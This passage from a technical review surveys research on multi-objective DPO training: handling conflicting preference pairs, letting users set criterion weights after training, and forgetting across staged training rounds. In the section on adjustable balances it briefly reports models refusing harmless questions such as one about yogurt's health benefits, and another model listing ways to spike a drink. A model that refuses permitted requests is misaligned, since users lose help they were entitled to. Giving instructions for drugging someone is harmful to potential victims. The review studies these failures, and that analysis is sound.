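| Loss with the divergence term | 100% | 24.7% | 21.0% |
| DPO on random pairs | 30% | 19.6% | 18.8% |
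| DPO on pairs that one overall reward model selects | 30% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| DPO on pairs with the most negative divergence | 30% | 26.1% | 24.7% |

Training on selected pairs gives better results than training on all of them, in a little over half the GPU time, and the advantage grows as conflicts increase. Avoiding conflicts accounts for only part of this advantage, and the method also seems to pick out clear, easy pairs. At the lower level of conflict, a filter that doesn't use the separate criteria achieves more than half of the method's improvement over random selection. Relabelling every pair by its average rating, which removes the contradictions but keeps all the data, reached only 22.2%.

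Zhang and colleagues also reversed the filter and trained on the pairs with the highest divergence. This made the model worse than it was before training, which they take as strong confirmation that such data should be removed. On a private dataset from Taobao Live, a shopping service, where a score of 1 means equal to the starting model, the reversed filter scored 0.48 and the original filter scored 1.43.

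This doesn't show that conflicting pairs are worthless. Each pair has a single label, and the reversed filter picks the pairs where that label contradicts most of the other criteria, so training on them is close to training on reversed preferences. If every criterion supplied a label, the same pairs would include the majority preference as well as the dissenting one. Zhang and colleagues also define conflicts as faults in the data, excluding real trade-offs between criteria, and they measure only overall quality. Deleting a dissenting label is right when the label is a mistake, but it discards accurate information when the label records that the fuller answer has worse citations.

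### The case for keeping conflicting pairs

Averaging opposed labels can destroy information. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) studied people who disagree because they hold different opinions. Ordinary DPO raised the reward margins for the majority's preferences, while the margins for the minority's were negative and kept falling. The researchers instead trained the model to state an opinion first and then write an answer that fits it. Each preference then applies only under the opinion behind it, so opposed labels no longer contradict each other.

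Vu and colleagues argue that conflicting pairs can be among the most informative. Their method, OGC-DPO, selects which labels to collect when labelling is expensive. Each candidate label covers one pair on one criterion, and its score is the product of two quantities. The first is the gap between the model's current preference and the label that a small estimator predicts. The second is how much the label's gradient would differ from those of labels already collected for that criterion.

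Suppose the model prefers the miscited answer to the thin one with probability 0.6, and the estimators predict that completeness labels will favour it 90% of the time and citation labels 20%. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.4. However the model changes, at least one gap will be 0.35 or more. When the criteria agree on a pair, both gaps can shrink to nearly zero. OGC-DPO therefore favours conflicting pairs, although it has no explicit rule for doing so. They made up 50% to 60% of the pairs it chose on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29% to 44% on UltraFeedback and 58% to 80% on HelpSteer.

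The model may have nothing more to learn from a pair even when the gap is large. In this example, with equal weights, the best compromise is a probability of 0.55, where both gaps are still 0.35 but the two labels cancel out. Only the novelty term stops OGC-DPO from repeatedly requesting similar labels.

The better evidence comes from an ablation in which Vu and colleagues reran OGC-DPO without conflicting pairs, using the same number of labels on pairs on which the criteria agree. The average reward fell for all three models on all three datasets. The drop was largest for Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.2-3B on PKU-SafeRLHF, and small on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer.

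Vu and colleagues distinguish informative conflicts from uninformative ones. In an informative example, a user asks for help with a phishing website. One answer refuses and offers guidance on collecting data legitimately, while the other only refuses. The first scores 16.9 points higher on helpfulness and 6.2 points lower on harmlessness, so the model can learn from the pair that a small loss on one criterion can bring a large gain on the other. In an uninformative example, two near-identical refusals to reveal a senator's address conflict because one scores 0.25 points higher on helpfulness and the other 2.7 points higher on harmlessness. A filter based only on which answer wins on each criterion deletes both pairs.

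This evidence is limited because the same reward models supplied both the labels and the final scores. Excluding conflicting pairs also changes which prompts the model trains on, and prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict may be the ones it most needs to practise. Finally, every version of the policy was trained with RACO's clipped correction, so the ablation shows only that conflicting pairs help when the training method corrects for conflicts between gradients. They might not help under a plain weighted loss.

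### When a score contradicts the preference

Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, study a slightly different conflict, between a preference for one answer over another and a score given to each answer separately. In their pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the preferred answer is the one with the more detailed explanation, and in 71% of pairs it is the wrong answer.

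Ordinary DPO on such data makes the model more likely to choose wrong answers. Conflicting pairs push the error rate up and matching pairs push it down, so the result depends on the balance between them. Liu and Yan estimate this balance before training:

$$\rho^* = \frac{\text{total improvement in the score across matching pairs}}{\text{total worsening across conflicting pairs}}$$

If $\rho^*$ is at least 1, the matching pairs should offset the damage from the conflicting pairs, and the developer can leave the data unchanged. If it is below 1, the conflicting pairs should have an average weight of roughly $\rho^*$. On GSM8K, $\rho^*$ is about 29/71, or 0.4.

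Varying that weight shows what each policy costs. Both percentages are for choosing between the two answers in a pair:

| Average weight on conflicting pairs | Chance of choosing a wrong answer | Chance of choosing the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.3% | 35.1% |
| 0 (all removed) | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 37.9% | 42.3% |
| 0.5 | 39.2% | 43.4% |
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 42.2% | 45.3% |

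Removing every conflicting pair keeps only 7% of the preference gain that ordinary DPO achieves. On three other datasets it keeps 31% to 41%, and on a fourth the model does worse than before training. Liu and Yan conclude that removal loses too much of the gain. However, they measured the gain on the training pairs, including the removed ones, which a model will fit less well because it never trained on them. On GSM8K, most of the lost gain came from favouring detailed wrong answers, and removal gives by far the lowest error rate. For a developer who cares about correct arithmetic, removal is probably the better choice.

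Liu and Yan's own method, CoDPO, is a compromise. It sets the average weight on conflicting pairs to $\rho^*$ and reduces the weight most for severe conflicts. During training it also shifts each margin according to the difference in scores, much as MODPO does with the other criteria's rewards. On HelpSteer2, where the score penalises length, ordinary DPO made the expected answer 59 characters longer and CoDPO made it 19 longer. A judge model rated the two as tied in three quarters of comparisons. On GSM8K, CoDPO reduced the rise in errors from 12.9 points to 8.2, so the model was still worse at choosing correct answers than before training.

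The estimate correctly predicted which of six datasets would need intervention, although the weight at which the harm disappeared differed from $\rho^*$ by 0.05 to 0.30. Only PKU-SafeRLHF, where 2.5% of pairs conflicted, needed none. Vu and colleagues found conflicts in more than half of the pairs they selected for the same benchmark, but they used newly generated answers and different scoring models. The amount of conflict evidently depends on the answers and the scorer as much as on the criteria.

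### An experiment to decide between removing, repairing and keeping

None of these studies compares all three policies on the same data, and most change several things at once. A fair test would keep a fixed set of pairs on which the criteria agree and vary only what is added to it. Cited answers would suit this test well because a program can count the missing short answers and repair the citations. Each conflicting pair would contain a miscited answer and a thin one, and correcting the citations in the first would produce an answer better than both.

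| Added to the core | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Tests removal |
| More agreeing pairs | Shows the effect of having more data |
| Conflicting pairs, labelled for both criteria | Tests keeping |
| The same pairs at a reduced weight | Tests the compromise |
| The corrected answer, paired with each original | Tests repair |
| Equally good new answers to prompts without conflicts | Shows the effect of better answers alone |

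Each addition should contain the same number of pairs, and training should run for the same number of steps. The conflicting pairs should come in two versions, one with large differences on both criteria and one with differences so small that they could be scoring errors. Separate models should be trained on each set with the weighted loss and with RACO, at several weights. The final evaluation should score new answers and use a citation checker that was not used to build the pairs.

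If adding conflicting pairs to the core lowers the front, those pairs do harm, and a shortage of good pairs does not fully explain Li and colleagues' result. If the harm disappears under RACO, the update caused it. If only the pairs with small differences do harm, developers should filter by the size of the disagreement and keep the pairs that reflect real trade-offs. If repaired pairs do no better than equally good answers to other prompts, the value of repair comes from the new answers, and developers do not need to look for conflicts before writing them.

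## Leaving the balance open until after training

Most methods described so far fix the balance between criteria during training. *One Model for All* (2026) objects that this commits every user to a single average preference chosen by the developer. It distinguishes alignment, where the model is trained towards one fixed preference, from controllability, where the model behaves differently when a user states a different preference.

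Training a separate model for every balance soon becomes impractical. With weights in steps of 0.1, two criteria allow 11 combinations, three allow 66 and five allow 1,001, and MODPO would need a new model for each. Developers can avoid this in two main ways, by training one model per criterion and averaging them or by training a single model that takes the weights as an input.

### Averaging the parameters

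*Rewarded soups* (2023) proposed averaging for models trained on different rewards, and the same procedure works with DPO. The developer makes a copy of the starting model for each criterion and trains it on that criterion's preference pairs. If $\theta^{(k)}$ is the list of parameters of the model for criterion $k$, the model for a set of weights $w$ is

$$\theta(w) = \sum_k w_k\, \theta^{(k)}$$

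For example, if a parameter is 0.30 in the completeness model and 0.50 in the citation model, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a combined value of 0.35. Changing the balance means recalculating these averages with new weights, which requires no further training.

Averaging two models' parameters can fail because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. For example, if a network has two parameters and outputs their product, the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both output 1, but their average, (0, 0), outputs 0. Averaging is much more reliable when both models have moved only a little from the same starting point. If the same network starts at (1, 1), one round of training might move it to (1.1, 1) and another to (1, 1.1). Both settings output 1.1, and their average, (1.05, 1.05), outputs 1.1025.

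If the models stay close to their starting point, averaging their parameters also roughly averages the log probabilities they give to each answer. As with P-SACPO, averaging the log probabilities of exactly trained models would give the best model for the weighted sum of the rewards:

$$\pi_1^{w_1}\,\pi_2^{w_2} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2}{\beta}\right)$$

In the American independence example, averaging the models with equal weights gives the miscited, good and thin answers probabilities of 0.412, 0.285 and 0.303. The good answer had a probability of 0.387 after two full rounds of training. Its probability is lower here because each reward counts only half as much, so a developer who averages models may want a smaller β.

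### Averaged models against joint training

Ren, Xiao and colleagues compared the two approaches in *COS-DPO* (UAI 2025). They trained GPT-2 and Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested 11 weightings of the two criteria. Hypervolume is the area between the resulting front and a fixed poor result, so larger is better.

| Method | GPT-2: hypervolume | GPT-2: hours | Alpaca-7B: hypervolume | Alpaca-7B: hours |
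|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted DPO loss, one model per setting | 0.1767 | 4.2 | 0.1687 | 26.2 |
| Average of two DPO models | 0.1840 | 0.8 | 0.1427 | 4.8 |
| One model with the weights as input (COS-DPO) | 0.1942 | 0.4 | 0.1689 | 2.4 |

Averaging gave a higher hypervolume than the weighted loss on GPT-2 but a clearly lower one on the much larger Alpaca, where some mixtures collapsed. These hypervolumes come from losses on held-out pairs, so they don't measure the quality of new answers.

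Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) scored new answers in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*. Their averaged DPO models reached the highest reward on each single criterion and had a very wide front, but their compromises between the criteria were worse than those of a jointly trained model. Each model trained on one criterion did badly on the other, which made the averaged models worse. Zhou and colleagues also found that averaging performed worse than MODPO.

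The result is similar with reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B at equal weights. A judge model scored the averaged version 4.03 for helpfulness and 8.33 for harmlessness, and their jointly trained version 5.71 and 9.28.

Averaging can also be awkward to deploy. If every user picks different weights, the server has to build a different model for each user. Gupta and colleagues point out that this takes substantial resources even when training changes only a small set of added parameters. A service that offers three or four preset balances could avoid the problem by merging the models in advance.

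### MO-ODPO: weights in the prompt

Gupta and colleagues' own method, multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO), trains one model for all the settings. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw random weights that sum to one, rounded to one decimal place.
2. Write them at the start of the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
3. Have the current model write two answers to this prompt.
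4. Score both answers on each criterion with reward models, which see the original prompt without the weights. The answer with the higher weighted total becomes the chosen one.
5. Update the model with the ordinary DPO loss, using the prompt that includes the weights.

Suppose the model writes the miscited and thin answers. At a completeness weight of 0.8, the miscited answer scores 0.8 and the thin one 0.6, so the miscited answer is labelled as chosen. At a weight of 0.2, they score 0.2 and 0.9, so the thin answer is labelled as chosen instead. The two labels don't cancel out, because they belong to different prompts.

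The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. At α = 1 every combination is equally likely. A smaller α makes extreme weights more likely, and a larger one makes balanced weights more likely.

Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on conversations from Anthropic-HH, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on summarising Reddit posts. The summarising task had one reward for overall quality, which favours comprehensive summaries, and one for factual consistency, which favours short ones. On both tasks, MO-ODPO's front lay outside those of three alternatives: averaged reinforcement-learning models, reinforcement learning with the reward weights in the prompt, and imitation of answers with target scores in the prompt. MO-ODPO did about as well as five online DPO models with fixed reward weights, which together took 2.5 times as much compute.

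Gemini 1.0 Ultra also compared 1,000 answers from each method. To win, a method had to be better on one criterion and at least tie on the other. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15 points higher than the alternatives'. Its smallest lead was over reinforcement learning that also put the weights in the prompt, so putting them there may matter more than using DPO.

Length explains some of the advantage. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted 0.002 per token from the reward, MO-ODPO still had the best front, but the fronts were much closer together. They report only one run per experiment.

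### COS-DPO: a learned prefix and an adjustable β

COS-DPO, earlier called HyperDPO, also trains one model on random weights for the criteria, but it uses a fixed set of preference pairs. At each step it draws weights and minimises the weighted sum of each criterion's DPO loss. It needs no reward models, though every criterion needs its own labels.

Ren and colleagues give the model the weights as a continuous signal instead of as text. Two small networks turn the weights into two matrices, and the product of these matrices is a mask. The method multiplies the mask, entry by entry, with a trainable block the size of eight tokens, then places the result in front of the embedded prompt as a prefix. Weights of 0.70 and 0.71 therefore produce slightly different prefixes.

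The second adjustable quantity is β, which Ren and colleagues call the temperature. The DPO loss depends on β times the log ratios, so doubling β and halving every log ratio leaves it unchanged. If $s_\beta$ is the log probability after training at β and $s_0$ is that of the reference model, then an optimal model for $c\beta$ is

$$s_{c\beta} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)s_0 + \frac{1}{c}\,s_\beta$$

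In the first numerical example, training at β = 0.1 gave log ratios of +2 and −8. For β = 0.2, the formula gives +1 and −4, with the same margin of 1.0. A user could therefore move the model closer to its original behaviour without retraining.

Another version takes a separate β for each criterion as input, so it could stay close to the reference model on one criterion and move further from it on another. Ren and colleagues tested these β controls only on ranking search results, where the model gives each document a score. Applying the formula to text would require running both models and combining their predictions token by token, which only approximates the result for whole answers.

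On language models, COS-DPO's main benefit is speed. On Alpaca-7B, it reaches practically the same hypervolume as 11 separately trained models in an eleventh of the time.

### Which weights to train on

The choice of random weights can determine whether these methods work. Gupta and colleagues found that a small α on Anthropic-HH produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On summaries, the problem came instead from a large α, which made the answers cluster around one compromise.

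Lee, Cho and Park (2026) address this in *Which Preferences to Train On?* with MAESTRO, a method that adjusts the distribution of weights during training. It regularly tests the model on a few random weights, then raises the probability of sampling the weights with the lowest weighted reward. The model trains with reinforcement learning, and the prompt gives it the weights in an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful".

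These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B on harmlessness and helpfulness in BeaverTails. The first two columns of numbers are averages over five runs.

| Method | Hypervolume | Reward at the worst-served weights | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two specialists (*Rewarded soups*) | 8.79 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Average of models trained at 0.7/0.3 and 0.3/0.7 | 9.48 | 0.41 | 18.8 or more |
| Target scores in the prompt | 6.60 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
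| Weights built into added parameters (Panacea) | 7.72 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

Training a separate model for each of 11 settings took 102 GPU hours, and MAESTRO's front was at least as good as the one those models produced. MAESTRO also kept its lead when Lee and colleagues rescored the answers with reward models not used in training.

Adjusting the distribution accounts for only part of this. On harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO was modestly better than the same method with a fixed distribution. Its advantage was much larger on humour and helpfulness, where none of the three fixed distributions covered the front well. A low reward is an imperfect sign that a setting needs more training, because when criteria conflict, even a perfect model tends to get a lower total reward at balanced weights than at extreme ones.

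### Making the answers differ

A model can also learn to ignore the weights. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2-7B, the model's answers barely changed with the weights, even after more training. They suggest that the starting model matters. If one of the two sampled answers is better on both criteria, it is preferred whatever the weights are, so the model learns nothing about the weights from that pair. Lee and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters, whereas Gupta and colleagues trained a larger model in full.

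Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) had more success with MO-ODPO on Alpaca-7B and Qwen3-8B, but they found that answers written for different weights still had heavily overlapping scores. In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, they add a second loss. It takes an answer $y$ written for weights $w^+$ and draws some other weights $w^-$ at random:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta_w\,\ell(y, w^+) - \beta_w\,\ell(y, w^-)\big)$$

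Here $\ell(y, w)$ is the answer's log ratio when the prompt contains the weights $w$, and $\beta_w$ is a separate setting for this loss. The method treats the first term as a constant, so this loss only makes the answer less likely under the other weights.

| Task | Hypervolume: MO-ODPO | Hypervolume: with the new loss | Spread at fixed weights: MO-ODPO | Spread at fixed weights: with the new loss |
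|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, two criteria | 1.54 | 2.70 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Assistant, two criteria | 1.68 | 1.98 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Assistant, three criteria | 3.12 | 5.84 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

The spread measures how much the rewards vary when the weights stay the same, so a lower spread means more predictable behaviour. The safety results show a large gain, but the gain on the two-criterion assistant task is much smaller.

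The new loss may not account for all of the improvement. Xie and colleagues say that their method without this loss is equivalent to MO-ODPO, but the formulas differ. MO-ODPO gives each pair one label based on the weighted total, while their method labels the pair separately for each criterion and adds the weighted losses. An experiment that removed only the new loss would separate its effect from that of the different labelling.

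Rewarding differences has a more basic problem. Some questions have one answer that is best at every setting, and this loss makes that answer less likely whenever the random weights change. The loss also treats a change from 0.5 to 0.6 the same as a change from 0 to 1.

Stating the weights in the prompt doesn't work well for a model without this kind of training. *MATO* (2026) reports that prompts alone gave poor control over helpfulness and humour, while trained methods produced smooth fronts. Lee and colleagues also tested MAESTRO on a pair of criteria it hadn't been trained on, changing only the text of the prompt. Its answers covered four to five times the range of the starting model's answers to the same prompts.

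### The costs of an adjustable balance

MO-ODPO scores two new answers on every criterion at every step, so each criterion needs a reward model or a scoring program. For cited answers, PA-RAG's automatic checks could supply the scores, but running them on every new answer would slow training.

One model that serves every setting may also be weaker at the extremes. Gupta and colleagues' specialist models got higher rewards on their own criteria than MO-ODPO did. A user who always wants maximum brevity would probably do better with a model trained for brevity.

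Extreme weights also expose faults in the reward models. At settings that strongly favoured harmlessness, Lee and colleagues' models refused to answer questions such as "What are the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, while an independent one penalised them. An error in a reward model that has little effect at balanced weights can dominate the language model's behaviour when one criterion has nearly all the weight.

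Letting users choose the weights can also be unwise. With the helpfulness weight at 0.8, a model trained with MO-ODPO answered a question about spiking someone's drink by listing ways to do it, along with a warning. A developer could limit the range of the harmlessness weight, but would then again be deciding part of the balance.

Finally, people don't think of their preferences as numerical weights. Someone may know that they want a shorter answer without knowing whether to set the weight for brevity to 0.6 or 0.8. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the weights guide the outcome but don't guarantee it, even when every reward is scaled to roughly 0 to 1.

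In *Meta-Aligner*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to remove the need to set numerical weights by hand. A small network predicts the weights from the prompt, and the main model adjusts its answer to match. But part of the network's training target comes from the scores of the model's own answers, with more weight on the criteria where those answers scored well. This part of the target reflects what the model already does well on a prompt, which may differ from what the user wants.

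### Would anyone adjust correctness or citations?

An adjustable balance is most useful when reasonable people want different things, such as detailed or brief answers. Few people want a wrong answer with excellent citations, or a complete answer whose citations don't support it. In the American independence example, teaching the model to write the good answer matters much more than letting users choose between the miscited answer and the thin one.

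Adjusting the balance after training may have little effect. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward models prefer the same answer in a pair, where 50% would mean that the criteria are unrelated. Harmlessness and helpfulness agreed only 26% of the time, so there is a trade-off between them. For the quality and faithfulness of summaries, the figure was 44%. On that task, MAESTRO's hypervolume was almost the same as the better averaging method's, 1.48 against 1.47. With a different reward model for quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every setting, and even separately trained models differed only slightly. Faithfulness is the closest of these criteria to citation quality, so weights on completeness and citations might have just as little effect.

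The best evidence for a trade-off comes from experiments by Huang, Hu and colleagues, in which citation rewards reduced correctness much more on QAMPARI than on ASQA. But the developer could choose weights for each kind of question by testing, without asking the user to set them.

Users might reasonably want to choose how much support a claim needs before the model includes it. A journalist looking for leads may want every possible answer, even doubtful ones, while a lawyer may want only what the documents fully establish. In both cases, the citations should accurately show what each document supports. Weights on completeness and citation quality don't ensure this, because completeness can make up for bad citations when its weight is high. A fixed minimum for citation quality, combined with an adjustable threshold for including doubtful claims, would suit both users better.

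Gupta, Ren, Lee, Xie and their colleagues all trained their language models on chat, safety or summarisation data, so it is unclear how their methods would work on cited answers. An easy first step would be to sample pairs of cited answers from a model and count how often the answer with the higher completeness score has the lower citation score. If this is rare, a single fixed balance is probably enough.

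## Whether later training erases earlier gains, and whether gains transfer

Training in stages makes sense only if later rounds preserve most of the earlier gains, and it is more attractive if a round for one criterion also improves the others. The evidence so far is mixed. In PA-RAG, the robustness round usually improved citation precision before any citation training, and the citation round hardly changed exact match. But Lou and colleagues' plain staged model began to refuse harmless questions after its harmlessness round.

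### Four pairs of criteria, in both orders

The most direct test comes from Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one criterion and then on another, and scored it on both criteria after each round. They did this in both orders for four pairs of criteria:

- helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF, where the two criteria have almost entirely different prompts
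- verbosity and coherence in HelpSteer2
- helpfulness and harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF, where many harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer
- instruction following and honesty in UltraFeedback, which they expected to be compatible.

Each training round used the model from the previous round as its reference, but all the scoring used the original model, so scores from different rounds are comparable. The margin is the average gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected answers in held-out pairs. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which that gap is positive. The original model has a margin of 0 and an accuracy of 50% by definition. An accuracy of 55% means that training moved the model towards the chosen answer in 55% of pairs. The model may still prefer the chosen answer in the other 45%, since it may have strongly preferred it before training.

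The table shows how each second round affected the criterion trained first:

| Dataset | First criterion | Second criterion | Margin on the first: before → after | Accuracy on the first: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
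| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

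On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training removed 69% of the helpfulness margin, while helpfulness training removed 24% of the harmlessness margin. On UltraFeedback, the second round of training roughly doubled the margin on the criterion trained first. Part of the difference between the datasets may come from the amount of training, because the UltraFeedback rounds had 875 updates each and the HH-RLHF rounds had about 281.

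In PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training doubled the average helpfulness margin but lowered accuracy by ten points. This can happen if training spreads the margins out. Suppose seven of ten pairs have a margin of 1.2 and three have −0.7, so the average is 0.63 and accuracy is 70%. If six pairs then move to 5 and four to −4.5, the average rises to 1.2 while accuracy falls to 60%. Harmlessness training probably raised the margin sharply when the more helpful answer was also the safer one, and lowered it sharply when it wasn't. Bhandari and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy as the clearer sign of forgetting, which seems right because a few very large margins can dominate an average.

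### The same side effect without anything to forget

The scores after the first round also show how training on one criterion affects another that the model hasn't yet been trained on. Harmlessness training on HH-RLHF lowered the helpfulness margin by almost the same amount whether or not the model had already been trained on helpfulness. The drop was 0.508 when harmlessness training came first and 0.503 when it came after helpfulness training.

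This fits Tamine and colleagues' theoretical result that the effects of separate rounds add up. The margins allow a rough check:

| Criterion | Effect of its own training alone | Effect of the other training alone | Sum | Actual result, own training first | Actual result, own training last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness | 0.93 | −0.36 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness | 0.73 | −0.51 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
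| HelpSteer2: verbosity | 4.05 | −0.36 | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness | 14.07 | 1.32 | 15.39 | 16.93 | 13.18 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness | 0.62 | 0.76 | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| UltraFeedback: instruction following | 8.20 | 6.15 | 14.35 | 15.11 | 15.75 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 5.33 | 7.47 | 12.80 | 13.11 | 13.57 |

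Thirteen of the sixteen staged results are within 15% of the sum, and the other three are within 27%. This agreement is surprisingly good for such a simple rule, given how poorly real training meets the theory's assumptions.

On HH-RLHF, the two training orders produced similar final margins, 0.71 and 0.61 for harmlessness and 0.28 and 0.23 for helpfulness, even though the losses of 69% and 24% suggest that order matters a great deal. Most of the apparent forgetting is a side effect of harmlessness training, whether it comes first or second. A developer could therefore estimate the damage in advance by training on the new criterion alone and scoring the result on the old one.

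Bhandari and colleagues didn't train a model on all the criteria at once, so their results can't show whether the losses come from training in stages or from the criteria themselves.

### Which pairs change

Bhandari and colleagues also followed each pair separately, because averages can hide large changes in individual pairs. They measured the model's average log probability per token for the chosen answer minus that for the rejected one, with no reference model. After harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, only 39% of the helpfulness pairs had improved. On UltraFeedback, about 80% improved in either training order. Verbosity training left the average for coherence almost unchanged, but only 43% of the coherence pairs improved.

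They then sorted the pairs by their margin after the first round and split them into four equal groups. These are the changes in margin during the second round for four of the eight runs:

| Criterion trained first | Lowest margins | Second group | Third group | Highest margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence | +0.035 | +0.007 | −0.007 | −0.019 |
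| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | +0.019 | +0.048 | +0.234 | +1.027 |

On HH-RLHF, the pairs that later lost most were those the model was most confident about after helpfulness training. Some of this could be regression to the mean. A pair can end up in the top group partly by chance in the first round of training, and further training of any kind would tend to undo the effects of chance. The coherence results fit this explanation especially well, since the lowest group rose and the highest fell. Regression to the mean can't explain the results on PKU-SafeRLHF or UltraFeedback, where the top group gained most. A second round of training on unrelated data would show how much change to expect from further training alone.

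### Do near-perpendicular gradients rule out conflict?

If forgetting comes from the gradient conflicts that RACO tries to correct, the gradients for the two criteria should point in opposing directions. During the second round, Bhandari and colleagues compared the gradients for the current and earlier criteria on a fixed batch of pairs. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is −1 if they point in opposite directions, 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they point in the same direction.

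The average cosine between the gradients ranged from −0.007 to 0.028 across all eight runs, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that directly opposed gradients are probably not the main cause of forgetting. They suggest indirect causes instead, such as gradual drift, a stronger signal from one criterion, or the lack of further training on the earlier one. They call this evidence suggestive because it covers only the added parameters they trained and one reference batch.

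The UltraFeedback runs give a stronger reason to doubt the cosine measure. Training on instruction following alone raised honesty accuracy from 50% to 84.3%, so the two criteria evidently favour similar changes to the model. Yet the cosines were close to zero, at 0.004 and −0.001. Since the measure missed this clear agreement, it could also miss conflict.

Noise is a likely reason the gradients looked perpendicular. Suppose the gradient from each batch is a common signal of length 1 plus random noise of length 10. The cosine between two such gradients is about 1/101, or 0.01. Over 281 updates, however, the signals add up to 281, while the noise adds up to only about $10\sqrt{281} \approx 168$, so training would still move the model mainly in the common direction. Averaging each gradient over many batches before comparing them would give a much better test.

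Bhandari and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains an adapter made of pairs of small added matrices. Their adapter had about 1% as many parameters as the model. They found that its change during the second round was almost perpendicular to the adapter as it stood after the first round. But LoRA normally starts one matrix in each pair at random values and the other at zero. With 224 pairs and a smaller matrix dimension of 32, the usual starting values have a length of about $\sqrt{224 \times 32/3} \approx 48.9$. After the first round, the adapters had lengths of 48.8 to 49.4. The test therefore mostly compared the second round's change with random starting values, and the angle would have been close to 90 degrees almost regardless of what the second round did. Subtracting the starting values from the first-round adapter would fix this.

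The study is also limited to one model, two rounds and one random seed, and training all the parameters might cause more forgetting than training an adapter. The evaluation measures only the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers, not the quality of answers it writes. The margin between the chosen and rejected answers can grow even as the chosen answer becomes less likely. None of the four pairs of criteria closely resembles completeness and citation quality.

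### Forgetting between imitation and preference training

A more pessimistic theoretical result concerns a different pair of stages. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, studied DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning, as happens when a developer adapts an already aligned model to a new task. They judge the final model by a weighted sum of the two losses:

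$$\lambda f_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}$$

They prove that, for some datasets, the staged model's sum stays a fixed distance above the lowest possible value, however long each stage lasts. If training alternates between the two kinds instead, the gap after $T$ steps is at most of order $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, so it shrinks towards zero.

This doesn't contradict the theorem that staged and joint training reach the same model, because supervised fine-tuning has no reference model to preserve the earlier gains. If the fine-tuning data for the American independence question contained only the thin answer, exact training would raise that answer's probability to 1, whatever the model had learned in an earlier completeness round.

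Putting DPO last doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its earlier gains either. Fernando and colleagues point out that the KL penalty can't prevent forgetting when the preference and fine-tuning datasets differ. The DPO loss compares the model with its reference only on the preference prompts, so behaviour on the fine-tuning prompts can still drift.

The theorem has limits too. It shows that bad datasets exist but not that they are common. It also treats the model as a softmax over fixed features, which amounts to training only the last layer of a network. And PA-RAG, like most pipelines, runs fine-tuning first.

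The experiments suggest that the problem is real, though. Fernando and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on human preferences from HH-RLHF and on instructions with answers by GPT-4. Their simplest method tosses a weighted coin at each step to decide between a DPO update and a fine-tuning update. An adaptive version updates whichever loss is further from its best value, after weighting. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the models' answers with those in the preference dataset:

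| Method | 25% DPO | 50% DPO | 75% DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| Weighted sum of the losses | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| Alternating at random | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
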